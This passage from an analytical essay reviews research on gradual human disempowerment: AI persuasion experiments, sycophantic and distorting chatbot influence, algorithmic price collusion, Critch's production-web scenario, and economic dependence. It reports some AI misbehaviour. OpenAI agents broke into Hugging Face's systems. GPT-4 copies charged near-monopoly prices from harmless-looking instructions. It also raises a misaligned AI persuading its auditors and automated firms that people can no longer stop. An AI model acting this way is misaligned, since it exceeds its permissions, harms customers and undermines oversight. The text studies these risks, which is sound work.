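Other experiments changed what the ranking favours. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes one that used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds without the platform's help. Moving posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes and partisan animosity up the feed raised affective polarisation, and moving them down lowered it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users recruited in 2024 and fixed its ten main outcomes in advance. Four of the rankings aimed to reduce polarisation, and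 the fifth aimed to improve knowledge of the news. Its main finding is that polarisation can fall without a loss of engagement. If that is right, a platform could correct this harm at little commercial cost.

### What chatbots can do in a conversation

Unlike a feed, which selects from existing posts, a chatbot can answer one person's objections as they come up. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive AI systems and people were in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again.

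AI shifted opinion by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did. Its lead was 5.6 points over the winners of a persuasion tournament and 4.6 points over elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours, and they could win up to £1,000. After another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

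The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

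AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. A single conversation therefore had little lasting effect, but the experiments did not test daily conversations with a persuasive AI, and the participants were paid volunteers talking with strangers.

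Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could use persuasion on the people who audit it. Their results also suggest that auditors can partly defend themselves by insisting on short answers and taking time to check each claim, which removes much of what gave the AI its advantage.

### Influence in everyday use

The researchers in these experiments told the AI to persuade people, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for unwanted influence in ordinary use. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest for three kinds of distortion.

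The ratings measure a conversation's potential to lead someone to a false belief or to a judgement or action at odds with their own values. Researchers can't usually see those values or what the person did next. Some conversations contained signs that this had happened, such as a user who reported sending a message and regretting it. The table uses the rounded rates for severe potential from Anthropic's summary of the study.

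| Distortion | Example | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The chatbot confirms that relatives are spying on the user | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | The user adopts its verdict that a partner is "toxic" | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | The user sends a break-up message exactly as it wrote it | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

The last column can show a higher rate than the one before it because it includes conversations with only moderate potential. Mild potential was much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% for software development. Users mostly asked for this kind of help, such as whether they were in the wrong or what to text back, and seldom disputed the answer.

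Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval fell below average where users showed signs of having acted on a script or a moral verdict that didn't fit their values, but stayed above average where they showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Users who still hold a false belief, such as that their relatives are spying on them, have no reason to complain to the developer, whereas users who regret a message do.

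Whether this makes later models worse depends on how developers use approval. They often use it to train a preference model, also called a reward model. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out these distortions, generated 32 answers to each, and used a standard preference model to choose among them. Selecting more strongly for the answers it scored highest, a stand-in for training pressure, did not make distorting answers much more or less common. Anthropic says that sycophancy, the most common source of reality distortion in the study, has been declining from one generation of models to the next.

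Moderate or severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it continued over several months, and the study doesn't attribute it to any single cause. Conversations on sensitive subjects became more common, and the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have grown more willing to confide in the chatbot. The mix of ratings may also have changed, because a model that makes fewer basic mistakes draws fewer complaints about them.

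The rates of severe cases are low enough for small errors to matter. If the rating model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,300, those mistakes alone could produce the rate for reality distortion. This is possible even though its ratings came within one severity level of human ones more than 95% of the time. But people who act on bad advice often never return to say so, which would make the counts of actual distortion too low. The study covers one company's chatbot and treats each conversation separately, so it can't measure whether a person becomes more dependent over a year.

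### Culture without human carriers

Kulveit and colleagues extend the concern from individual minds to culture. Ideas, customs and stories have so far needed people to remember and pass them on. An idea that ruined everyone who held it would run short of people to spread it, which limited how harmful a culture could become. The Shakers, for example, a Christian sect that required celibacy, dwindled to a handful of members. If AI systems can write, select and circulate ideas among themselves, an idea could keep spreading even when it does its human audience no good.

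In the past, the need for human carriers only loosely limited which practices and ideas could survive. Foot-binding lasted for centuries among people it crippled, and books preserve ideas that nobody holds any more, although until recently a person had to decide to reprint them. The argument therefore requires only that human carriers ruled out the worst cases.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, has replied that people would still control demand. On this view, if people choose which songs to play, it matters little whether a person or a machine writes them. Most people already consume far more culture than they create, and producers still have to please them. Some evidence supports him. Opinions mostly drift back after a persuasive conversation, people regret messages that didn't sound like them, and a feed can apparently become less hostile without losing its audience.

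But demand gives people control only if they form their tastes at least partly without the producers' influence. The reader of the invented feed gets exactly the mix she chooses, but what the feed showed her partly shaped that choice. The users who followed new activists on X also changed what they would see later. The reply is strongest for harms that people notice quickly, like a regretted text message, and weakest for false beliefs, because the people who hold them are satisfied.

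It also covers only culture whose audience is human. When software picks the sources for a summary or screens the manuscripts a publisher sees, human taste influences the outcome only through the software's instructions. Sharma and colleagues describe another case, in which people working with AI outcompete people working alone because they are faster or more capable, even though what they produce doesn't reflect their own values. Employers could then prefer human-AI teams even if nobody on them would defend what they made.

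## How competition among automated systems pushes human decision-makers out

An employer that prefers human-AI teams may only be trying to keep up with its rivals. Competition often produces results that nobody asked for and no system was given as an objective. Economists have closely studied one such result. When rival firms use software to set prices and tell it only to maximise profit, prices can settle well above the competitive level, even though nobody told the programs to cooperate.

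### Two programs that learn to charge more

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market in which two firms set prices using Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each firm's program kept a table that estimated the long-run profit from each of 15 prices, given the two prices that the firms had charged in the previous period. With 225 possible pairs of past prices, the table had 3,375 entries. After each period, the program changed one entry from Q to (1 − α)Q + α(π + δM), where π is the profit just earned and M is the highest estimate in the table for the new pair of past prices. The learning rate α sets the weight of new experience, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The programs chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time. They could not communicate and started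 with no information about the market.

Calvano and colleagues placed the resulting profits on a scale from 0% (ordinary competition) to 100% (a perfect cartel). Across a wide range of settings, profits ended up between 70% and 90%. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. When they lowered δ, the weight the programs gave to future profits, from 0.95 to 0.35, the figure fell to 16%. The researchers concluded that each program had learned to punish undercutting.

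Later work has challenged that conclusion, though not the finding that prices stayed high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and saw the same price cuts and recoveries. They then switched learning off and examined what each program would do in every situation. A forced price rise set off the same drop as a price cut, so the response was not specific to cheating. A one-period undercut lost money in 92% of pairs, as in the original study. But the most profitable deviation, which they calculated exactly, would have brought an average gain of 17.5%. They argue that the high prices lasted because neither program ever tried that deviation.

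The reason prices stay high affects how long they would last outside a simulation. If an effective threat holds prices up, a cleverer rival cannot gain by cutting them. If the programs have merely failed to find a profitable price cut, a rival that searches more thoroughly can find it, and competition may bring prices down again. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite work by Asker and colleagues in which short-sighted programs priced competitively once they also calculated what other prices would have earned. However, *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that under certain conditions Q-learning firms lock in high prices when they stop experimenting, and gives a minimum probability of this happening.

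Another obstacle is that the programs learn slowly. At a mid-range setting they needed 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years with a price change every five minutes. Firms could train their programs in simulations first, but what a program learns with one partner is of little use with another. When Calvano and colleagues rematched trained programs, the profit measure dropped from 85% to about 20%. It recovered most of the way, in less than a tenth of the original training time, because the programs were still learning. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) also finds little evidence that real firms use Q-learning much. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) shows that more advanced methods can learn to collude much faster in the same simulated market, but they did so only in some runs.

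### Petrol stations and language models

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public authority. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it, so they looked for stations where several aspects of pricing, such as the number of daily price changes and the speed of response to rivals, changed abruptly at about the same time. Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted it.

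In a summary, two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report that about 20% of stations appeared to have adopted the software and that adoption raised their margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) by roughly 15%. There was no such rise at stations with no local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40%.

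An earlier working paper, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020), found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a two-station market had adopted pricing software. By then, stations had become more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The delay suggests that the software learned to avoid competing, since software that was just bad at competing should have raised margins from the start. But the researchers could not see which products the stations used. If neighbouring stations bought the same one, its supplier may have coordinated their prices by pooling their data. The researchers also knew of no direct evidence that any company in the market had behaved anti-competitively.

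The petrol study supports the claim that delegation can change a market in a way nobody chose, but it gives less support to the idea that competition forces firms to delegate. In the 2020 version, margins did not change when only one of two stations adopted the software, so keeping a human price-setter does not seem to have put a station at a disadvantage. However, margins do not include any wages the software saves. Clark and Ershov also report developers' claims that a large majority of buyers let the software run without human intervention.

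Language models avoid the long training that makes Q-learning impractical. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 periods. In each period, each copy received the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the period before. The researchers did 21 runs with each of two sets of instructions, both of which asked for the highest long-run profit without mentioning cooperation. Prices were above the competitive level with both sets, but lower with the one that mentioned selling more by undercutting. The set that repeated the profit goal led to profits close to those of a monopoly.

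Fish and colleagues also rewound the simulation and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model then charged substantially more, which is evidence that such notes influence prices rather than just describe them. In a later version of the study, they report that the findings hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. An owner could therefore get near-monopoly prices from an instruction that looks harmless.

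The result also depends on which models compete. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran four-firm markets with the cheapest models from four developers, 20 times for each combination. On the same scale from competition to monopoly, markets of Claude models reached 79%, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT markets showed no gain because their prices drifted so high that customers left. Mixing the models did not by itself lower the figures. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most. Gemini, which tended to open with the highest prices, earned less than both DeepSeek and Claude.

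If every firm switched to the model that earned the most, all four would end up using DeepSeek, whose own markets were fairly competitive. This is a guess, because Lee kept the models in each market fixed, but it illustrates that competition among automated systems can also undo a harmful result.

### The production web

Pricing software leaves its owners in charge of the rest of the business. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch imagines competition removing people from everything else too. His main story has five stages.

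1. Several technology companies sell software that helps managers run their firms. It works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and some chief executives do the same. Firms that hold back fall behind.
2. The most automated firms negotiate faster and increasingly trade with one another, in materials, construction, property and utilities. Together they can soon operate without anything from outside. One of them develops software that does engineering work, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years most of their human workers have left, with generous pensions.
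3. Goods become very cheap. Each firm's objective is roughly to maximise production, but its real objective lies in a large network of parameters that nobody can read. The firms switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators can no longer follow the money.
4. Even board members cannot tell whether the firms serve people or merely keep them content. Since competition law looks for harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well, nobody can build a case against the firms.
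5. People finally agree that the firms are working against their long-term survival. By then the factories are well defended and supply everyone's basic needs, so nobody can stop them. They use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

Critch retells the story in two variants, one in which engineers are automated before managers and one in which banks keep up by automating themselves. In the second, governments demand detailed reports from the firms, but countries with looser rules attract the business, and the others relax theirs. Both variants end the same way as the original story. Critch calls this kind of pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to play out whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant, where if something distracts one walker, the group carries on and the walker catches up. Different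 people may lead at different times without changing the destination. It may even be easier to talk the whole group into another plan than to keep one person away.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains it in terms of roles. To understand such a process, he would look at whether a market has monopolies, unions or captured regulators before looking at what any particular firm might do. Critch sees competitive pressure to produce as the process that runs through all his stories. He would therefore reduce that pressure as well as improve individual systems. He and Christiano disagree about how much improving individual systems could achieve alone.

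Critch wrote all three stories, so their shared ending does not show that the process is robust. The pricing experiments are a better test, though a small one, and their results are mixed. Programs that kept learning returned to fairly high prices with new partners, as the concept predicts, but programs with learning switched off did not. In Lee's markets, replacing one developer's model with another's could change the outcome completely. Anyone who thinks competition will remove people from decisions, whoever the competitors are, would have to show this for the market in question.

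### How the size of the advantage matters

Critch's process pushes people out of decisions as long as firms without human review grow faster than the rest, even if nobody wants that outcome. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes a similar argument about AI systems themselves. Natural selection can act on anything that varies, passes on its traits and spreads at a rate that depends on them. Hendrycks expects competition among companies and armies to favour AI agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power.

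But selection favours whatever traits help a system spread, and those traits depend on who is choosing. People bred dogs from wolves by keeping the animals they could live with, and buyers or regulators could likewise reject deceptive systems. Hendrycks's conclusion holds only if competition is strong enough to override such choices.

Suppose firms without human review start with 1% of a market, so the ratio of their business to that of all other firms is 1/99. If they grow by a fraction g each year and the others by h, the ratio is multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + h) every year. They hold half the market when the ratio reaches 1, which takes ln 99 ÷ ln[(1 + g)/(1 + h)] years. The table assumes the other firms grow 5% a year.

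| Yearly growth without review | Years to reach half | Years to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 485 | 717 |
| 10% | 99 | 146 |
| 30% | 22 | 32 |

If firms without human review grew by 10% a year, several generations of voters and legislators would have time to respond. At 30%, the change would happen within one career and be easy to underestimate for much of that time. These firms would have only about 8% of the market after ten years, but would reach half less than twelve years later. Firms that kept human review would almost triple in size over the same 22 years. People's share of the decisions could halve without any of those firms going bankrupt, so this would be a case of relative disempowerment.

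The calculation assumes a constant advantage and firms that never change their methods. The change would come sooner if slower firms copied the faster ones, and later or not at all if removing review led to expensive mistakes. Firms growing at 10% would lose their whole advantage if accidents, fines and departing customers wiped out 4.5% of their business every year, while firms growing at 30% would have to lose 19%. A modest liability rule could therefore stop the growth of the 10% firms but would hardly slow the 30% firms. Much of the disagreement about competition is about how large an advantage automated firms would have, which the pricing studies do not measure.

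### Reasons to expect weaker pressure

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson doubts that competition would be strong enough to remove presidents and chief executives, who have the most to lose. Because a few countries and a few companies lead in AI, perhaps only dozens of people would have to coordinate. Governments can regulate the companies, and the leaders will deal with each other many times. If intent alignment is solved, they can also get honest AI advice about what is coming. Davidson cannot find a concrete trade-off that would force these leaders to compete until they lost control themselves. He guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

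In game theory, rivals that deal with each other repeatedly can sustain restraint. Suppose two companies each gain 3 a year while both keep people in charge of important decisions. If one automates those decisions, it gains 5 in the first year, but its rival then does the same and both gain 1 a year from then on. Each company does better by keeping people in charge as long as it values next year's gain at more than half of this year's. This no longer holds if the first to automate wins a permanent lead, because its rival then has no later chance to respond. Each company must also be able to see what the other is doing, and training runs, unlike petrol prices, are usually not public.

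The pricing studies partly support Davidson here. In most of them, automated rivals that met repeatedly competed less fiercely than economists would expect, which hurt customers. Weaker competition could also help companies that wanted to keep people in charge. But coordination gets harder with more participants. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the profit measure fell from 85% with two firms to 56% with four.

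Davidson tries to make the strongest case against his own view by imagining a more crowded world, with about 20 leading AI companies spread over several rival blocs and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt those companies' models. The AI systems do not seek power but are somewhat misaligned, and anyone who uses them gains an advantage. People adopt beliefs that justify using them, while more cautious investors hold a shrinking share of the economy. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected. Which version is more realistic depends partly on whether a few companies keep their lead, which he does not try to settle.

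Regulation could weaken the pressure too, but current competition law is poorly suited to the problem. Clark and Ershov note that in most countries a firm breaks no competition law by adopting pricing software on its own, even if prices then rise as they would under a cartel. Investigators do have one new advantage, according to Calvano and colleagues, because they can obtain a pricing program and test it in a simulated market, which they could never do with a sales manager. Rules of this kind work best within one country. Between countries, they might fail because governments relax them to attract business, as in Critch's variant.

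Davidson also observes that competition gives nobody a reason to let AI systems own property. An owner can compete by letting AI systems run a business without oversight and still collect the profits. On this view, competition could remove people from decision-making long before it affected what they own.

### What AI companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The competitive argument predicts this kind of change, in which a company makes its restraint depend on what its rivals do.

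Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused or delayed some of their training that summer. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI halted one type of training on its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September, after further incidents, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

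These pauses fit Davidson's view that people in charge will act to keep control of their own systems. But they followed incidents, and two weeks is only about 4% of a year's training time. A delay that short does not show whether a company would accept falling behind. The September pause is a better test because it had no fixed end.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call and promised to match that commitment, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down. The quick replies support Davidson's point that a small number of leaders can deal with one another directly, but the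 commitment both companies made did not require either to slow down.

AI companies are delegating more of their own research to AI. Anthropic says that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully still needed human intervention.

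A company may delegate research simply because the systems do it well, so the figures show how fast delegation is spreading but not how much of it is due to competition. Evidence of competitive pressure would be clearer if a company believed people should stay involved in a decision but removed them because a competitor had done so. Anthropic's policy change in February comes closest, although it concerned when to pause development and did not remove anyone from a decision.

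## What happens when economies and states no longer depend on people

A company that removes people from its decisions may still need them as customers, and the government that regulates it still needs them as taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence has done more than elections to keep institutions serving people. If so, people could lose most of their influence once institutions stop needing them, even if they keep all their formal rights.

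### Deliberate influence and being needed

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or refuse to work in an industry they dislike. They also influence institutions without trying. A government that wants more revenue has a reason to build schools, because educated people earn more and pay more tax. Silicon Valley technology companies have done their programmers' laundry to keep them from leaving for a competitor.

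People's influence over employers and governments often depends on being needed. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers' work. A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, but a government that loses an election leaves office partly because soldiers and officials might stop obeying it if it stayed. If machines replaced those soldiers and officials, votes would not immediately become worthless, but governments would have less reason to accept defeat.

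People gain influence from being needed only if they can withhold what they provide. Plantation owners needed their slaves and still treated them brutally. In Britain, real wages stagnated between about 1790 and 1830 while output per worker rose rapidly, even though the new factories needed workers throughout. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) attributes the stagnation to workers' lack of bargaining power.

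### Wages and spending

In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of GDP (the value of everything the economy produces in a year) for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Consumer spending makes up about 70%, and most people can spend mainly because they work. If pay fell to zero, households would need other income equal to 60% of GDP, such as dividends or benefits, to replace it.

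The first figure, labour's share, also counts against the argument because it held steady through electrification and the spread of computers, both of which automated a great deal of work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to know which sum to do, and AI may learn to do both. They also expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that they think machines will soon have, which would make people less useful even before the machines arrive.

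*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what could happen to wages. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task people can. In the model, work consists of many small tasks, and machines need more computing power for some than for others. Machines can do any task that needs less than a certain amount, and that amount rises over time. The tasks depend on one another, so doing more of one is of little use without more of the others.

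In this model, automation first raises wages because people still do the tasks that limit total output. As machines take over more tasks, displaced workers crowd into the few that remain, and their pay falls. Eventually an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra unit of capital, which here includes machines. This happens when Φ/(1 − Φ) reaches the amount of capital per worker, where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do.

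The table uses Korinek and Suh's formula and starting values but, unlike their simulations, keeps capital fixed at 4.6 units per worker.

| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 2.14 | 1.40 | 66% |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 46% |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 | 22% |
| 82% or more | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |

Output rises by almost a third while the wage falls by nearly two-thirds, and the wage stops falling while people are still needed for 18% of tasks. In reality, firms would build more machines, which would make the remaining human work more valuable. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation, and they simulate four versions of that race.

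In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and wages and output both grow at roughly 2% a year indefinitely. In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do every task within 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete, while output eventually grows by 18% a year. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the last scenario, a burst of automation makes wages collapse but leaves many tasks that are hard to automate, and wages start to recover around the ninth year as capital accumulates.

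The results depend on the model's other assumptions. When Korinek and Suh added a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that earned 10% of income, wages peaked after about ten years even at the business-as-usual pace. But wages rose when research was automated as well as production. They also rose when society kept enough of what Korinek and Suh call "nostalgic jobs", such as priest or judge, which are reserved for people even though machines could do them.

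Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), doubt that jobs people prefer humans to do would protect workers. Parents may well prefer human teachers, but governments would have less reason to pay for schools if educated workers no longer brought in revenue. This is a good objection for jobs that depend on public money or other workers' spending, but a weaker one for jobs like waiting on rich owners who like being served by a human.

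### What the employment figures show so far

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report no widespread displacement of workers in their August update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*. But they find that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers.

That gap would fit the prediction that firms stop training people for work they expect to automate, but it would also fit an ordinary hiring slump in the same occupations, which tends to hit young applicants first. The gap compares one group with another, so it does not measure how many jobs have disappeared, and young people in these occupations are a small part of the workforce. Irwin and colleagues, who want governments to prepare taxes on AI, also consider it unsettled whether mass unemployment will happen.

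Steady wages would not rule out a later collapse. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages are still rising a few years before they collapse, so early data would look much the same as in the scenario where they rise forever. The scenarios differ in how many tasks machines still cannot do and how quickly that number is falling. A long decline in labour's share of national income would be more informative than a bad year for graduates, though it could have causes other than AI.

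### Taxpayers, soldiers and officials

Drago and Laine argue that governments and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten an institution's hold on power. They use the term "intelligence curse" for what would happen if AI removed the financial reason. Institutions that earn their income from AI would stop investing in people because it would no longer be profitable.

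Taxes are the clearest example. In 2022, company taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue on average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If the share from AI companies rose towards oil's share in these two countries, Drago and Laine would see it as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun.

But the money might not reach governments. Irwin and colleagues point out that taxes on labour are the largest source of public revenue and that multinational AI companies can move their profits to low-tax countries. A state in that position would be poor, and might depend on its citizens' cooperation more than before.

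Kulveit and colleagues note that even a dictator needs people to staff the security services. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Automated surveillance and weapons could remove this restraint, and a state that could predict protests might prevent them. Less dramatically, automation could also remove the discretion that officials now have in interpreting and enforcing the law. If software drafted and interpreted the rules, citizens might need software of their own to understand them.

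Governments could stop needing people for some kinds of work before others. Software can already do some office work, but replacing an army or a police force would also require large numbers of capable robots. Voters would have some time to protect themselves if wages fell while the state still relied on human soldiers and officials, but much less if the security services were automated first.

### The evidence from oil-funded states

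States that get most of their income from natural resources, known as rentier states, are the closest existing comparison. Their rulers can fund the government without taxing many people, so they have less reason to educate citizens or let them vote. They can also spend the money on patronage and police.

Results differed greatly between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which Drago and Laine compare using work by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocracies like Oman provide generous welfare because they face credible threats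 of revolt. Drago and Laine accept this but expect AI to make revolt much harder, and they note that a ruler who gives way can later return to repression.

Oil may not harm democracy in general. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that earlier studies had confused the effects of oil with other lasting differences between countries. They compared each country with itself over a long period, with some data going back to 1800. Greater reliance on resources was not associated with more authoritarian rule, and in many of their tests it was associated with less.

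Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that this was true only until the 1970s. Until then, a few international companies took most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, or five times the rate under a stricter definition of an oil producer.

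They also criticised Haber and Menaldo for relying on the observation that most of 53 resource-reliant states became more democratic over time. Countries without oil became more democratic faster, so the comparison has to include them.

Even the later pattern does not hold everywhere. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by Thad Dunning on Latin America, where dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it. Norway has saved its oil income in a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. It was already a stable democracy with capable officials when it found oil.

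Andersen and Ross make the stronger case for the period since 1980, because they explain why the two studies disagree and their result holds under several changes of method. But they find that oil helps existing autocracies last, while the intelligence curse also predicts that established democracies would stop serving their citizens. The oil evidence supports that prediction much less. Norway is a counterexample, although it still needs human workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

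Oil inhibited democracy only after governments took control of the income from foreign companies in the 1970s. If private companies keep most of the profits from AI, the period before then may be the better comparison. A self-sufficient state would be less likely in that case, but it would still be unclear what the companies and their owners would do with the money.

### If people still own the capital

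In Korinek and Suh's model, a single household owns all the labour and all the capital. When wages collapse, the household's income continues to rise because it also receives the profits that replace them. The main objection to the economic argument, which Davidson sets out in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is similar. Income that no longer goes to workers goes to the owners of capital, and those owners are people. They can hire AI systems to invest it, so they don't need to be good at business themselves.

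Davidson adds two reasons this would hold even if AI systems earned wages. Developers can make as many copies of an AI system as their computers can run, so competition between copies could push the wage down to little more than the cost of running a copy. If the wage stayed high, governments could tax more than half of it and give the proceeds to people.

On this view, the likely result is power concentration, because a small share of people own most capital and everyone else would lose wages and bargaining power. Owners might not intend this, since they would only have to let markets continue as before. Much of what Drago and Laine describe fits power concentration better than a loss of control by humanity as a whole. They imagine an economy that bypasses ordinary consumers but still serves the human purposes of governments and rich individuals, such as colonising Mars.

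The difference might seem small to a family with no capital. It matters more for whether the situation can change, because owners can quarrel, give in to pressure, or die and leave their wealth to heirs who think differently.

Jan Kulveit replied to Davidson that owning something on paper is a weak form of control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though kings once had a real say in what the taxes were and how the money was spent. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their powers quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up their remaining powers with those examples in mind. The history therefore shows that formal and real power can separate, but it is poor evidence that this happens without anyone noticing.

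Kulveit also argued that people who live on investments depend more heavily on the state, because the state enforces property rights. Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state. That is true, but losing savings is worse for someone with no other income than for a worker who can keep earning. People also need to be able to invest. One commenter pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. That again suggests power concentrating among some people rather than humanity losing control, since those who could invest were still human.

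### Machines that own property or spend unfaithfully

For all people to lose economic influence, some wealth has to stop being used in its human owners' interests. Davidson sees two ways this could happen. AI systems could come to own property themselves, or they could manage people's property without representing the owners' interests. Davidson thinks the case for gradual disempowerment needs at least one of these to happen.

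Laws could give AI systems property rights, perhaps because people came to sympathise with them. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that some systems might in effect own themselves. Davidson thinks competition gives owners no reason to allow this, and a legislature could refuse, so this route depends mostly on people's attitudes changing.

Unfaithful management can take control of wealth away from its owners without any change in the law. Suppose that each year 2% of the wealth people still direct is diverted to uses they would reject if they understood them. Suppose also that the diverted wealth grows at the same rate as the rest and never returns to its owners' purposes. After t years, people would direct 0.98^t of the total, which is 49% after 35 years and 24% after 70. If 0.5% were diverted each year, they would still direct 84% after 35 years. If 5% were diverted, they would direct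 17%.

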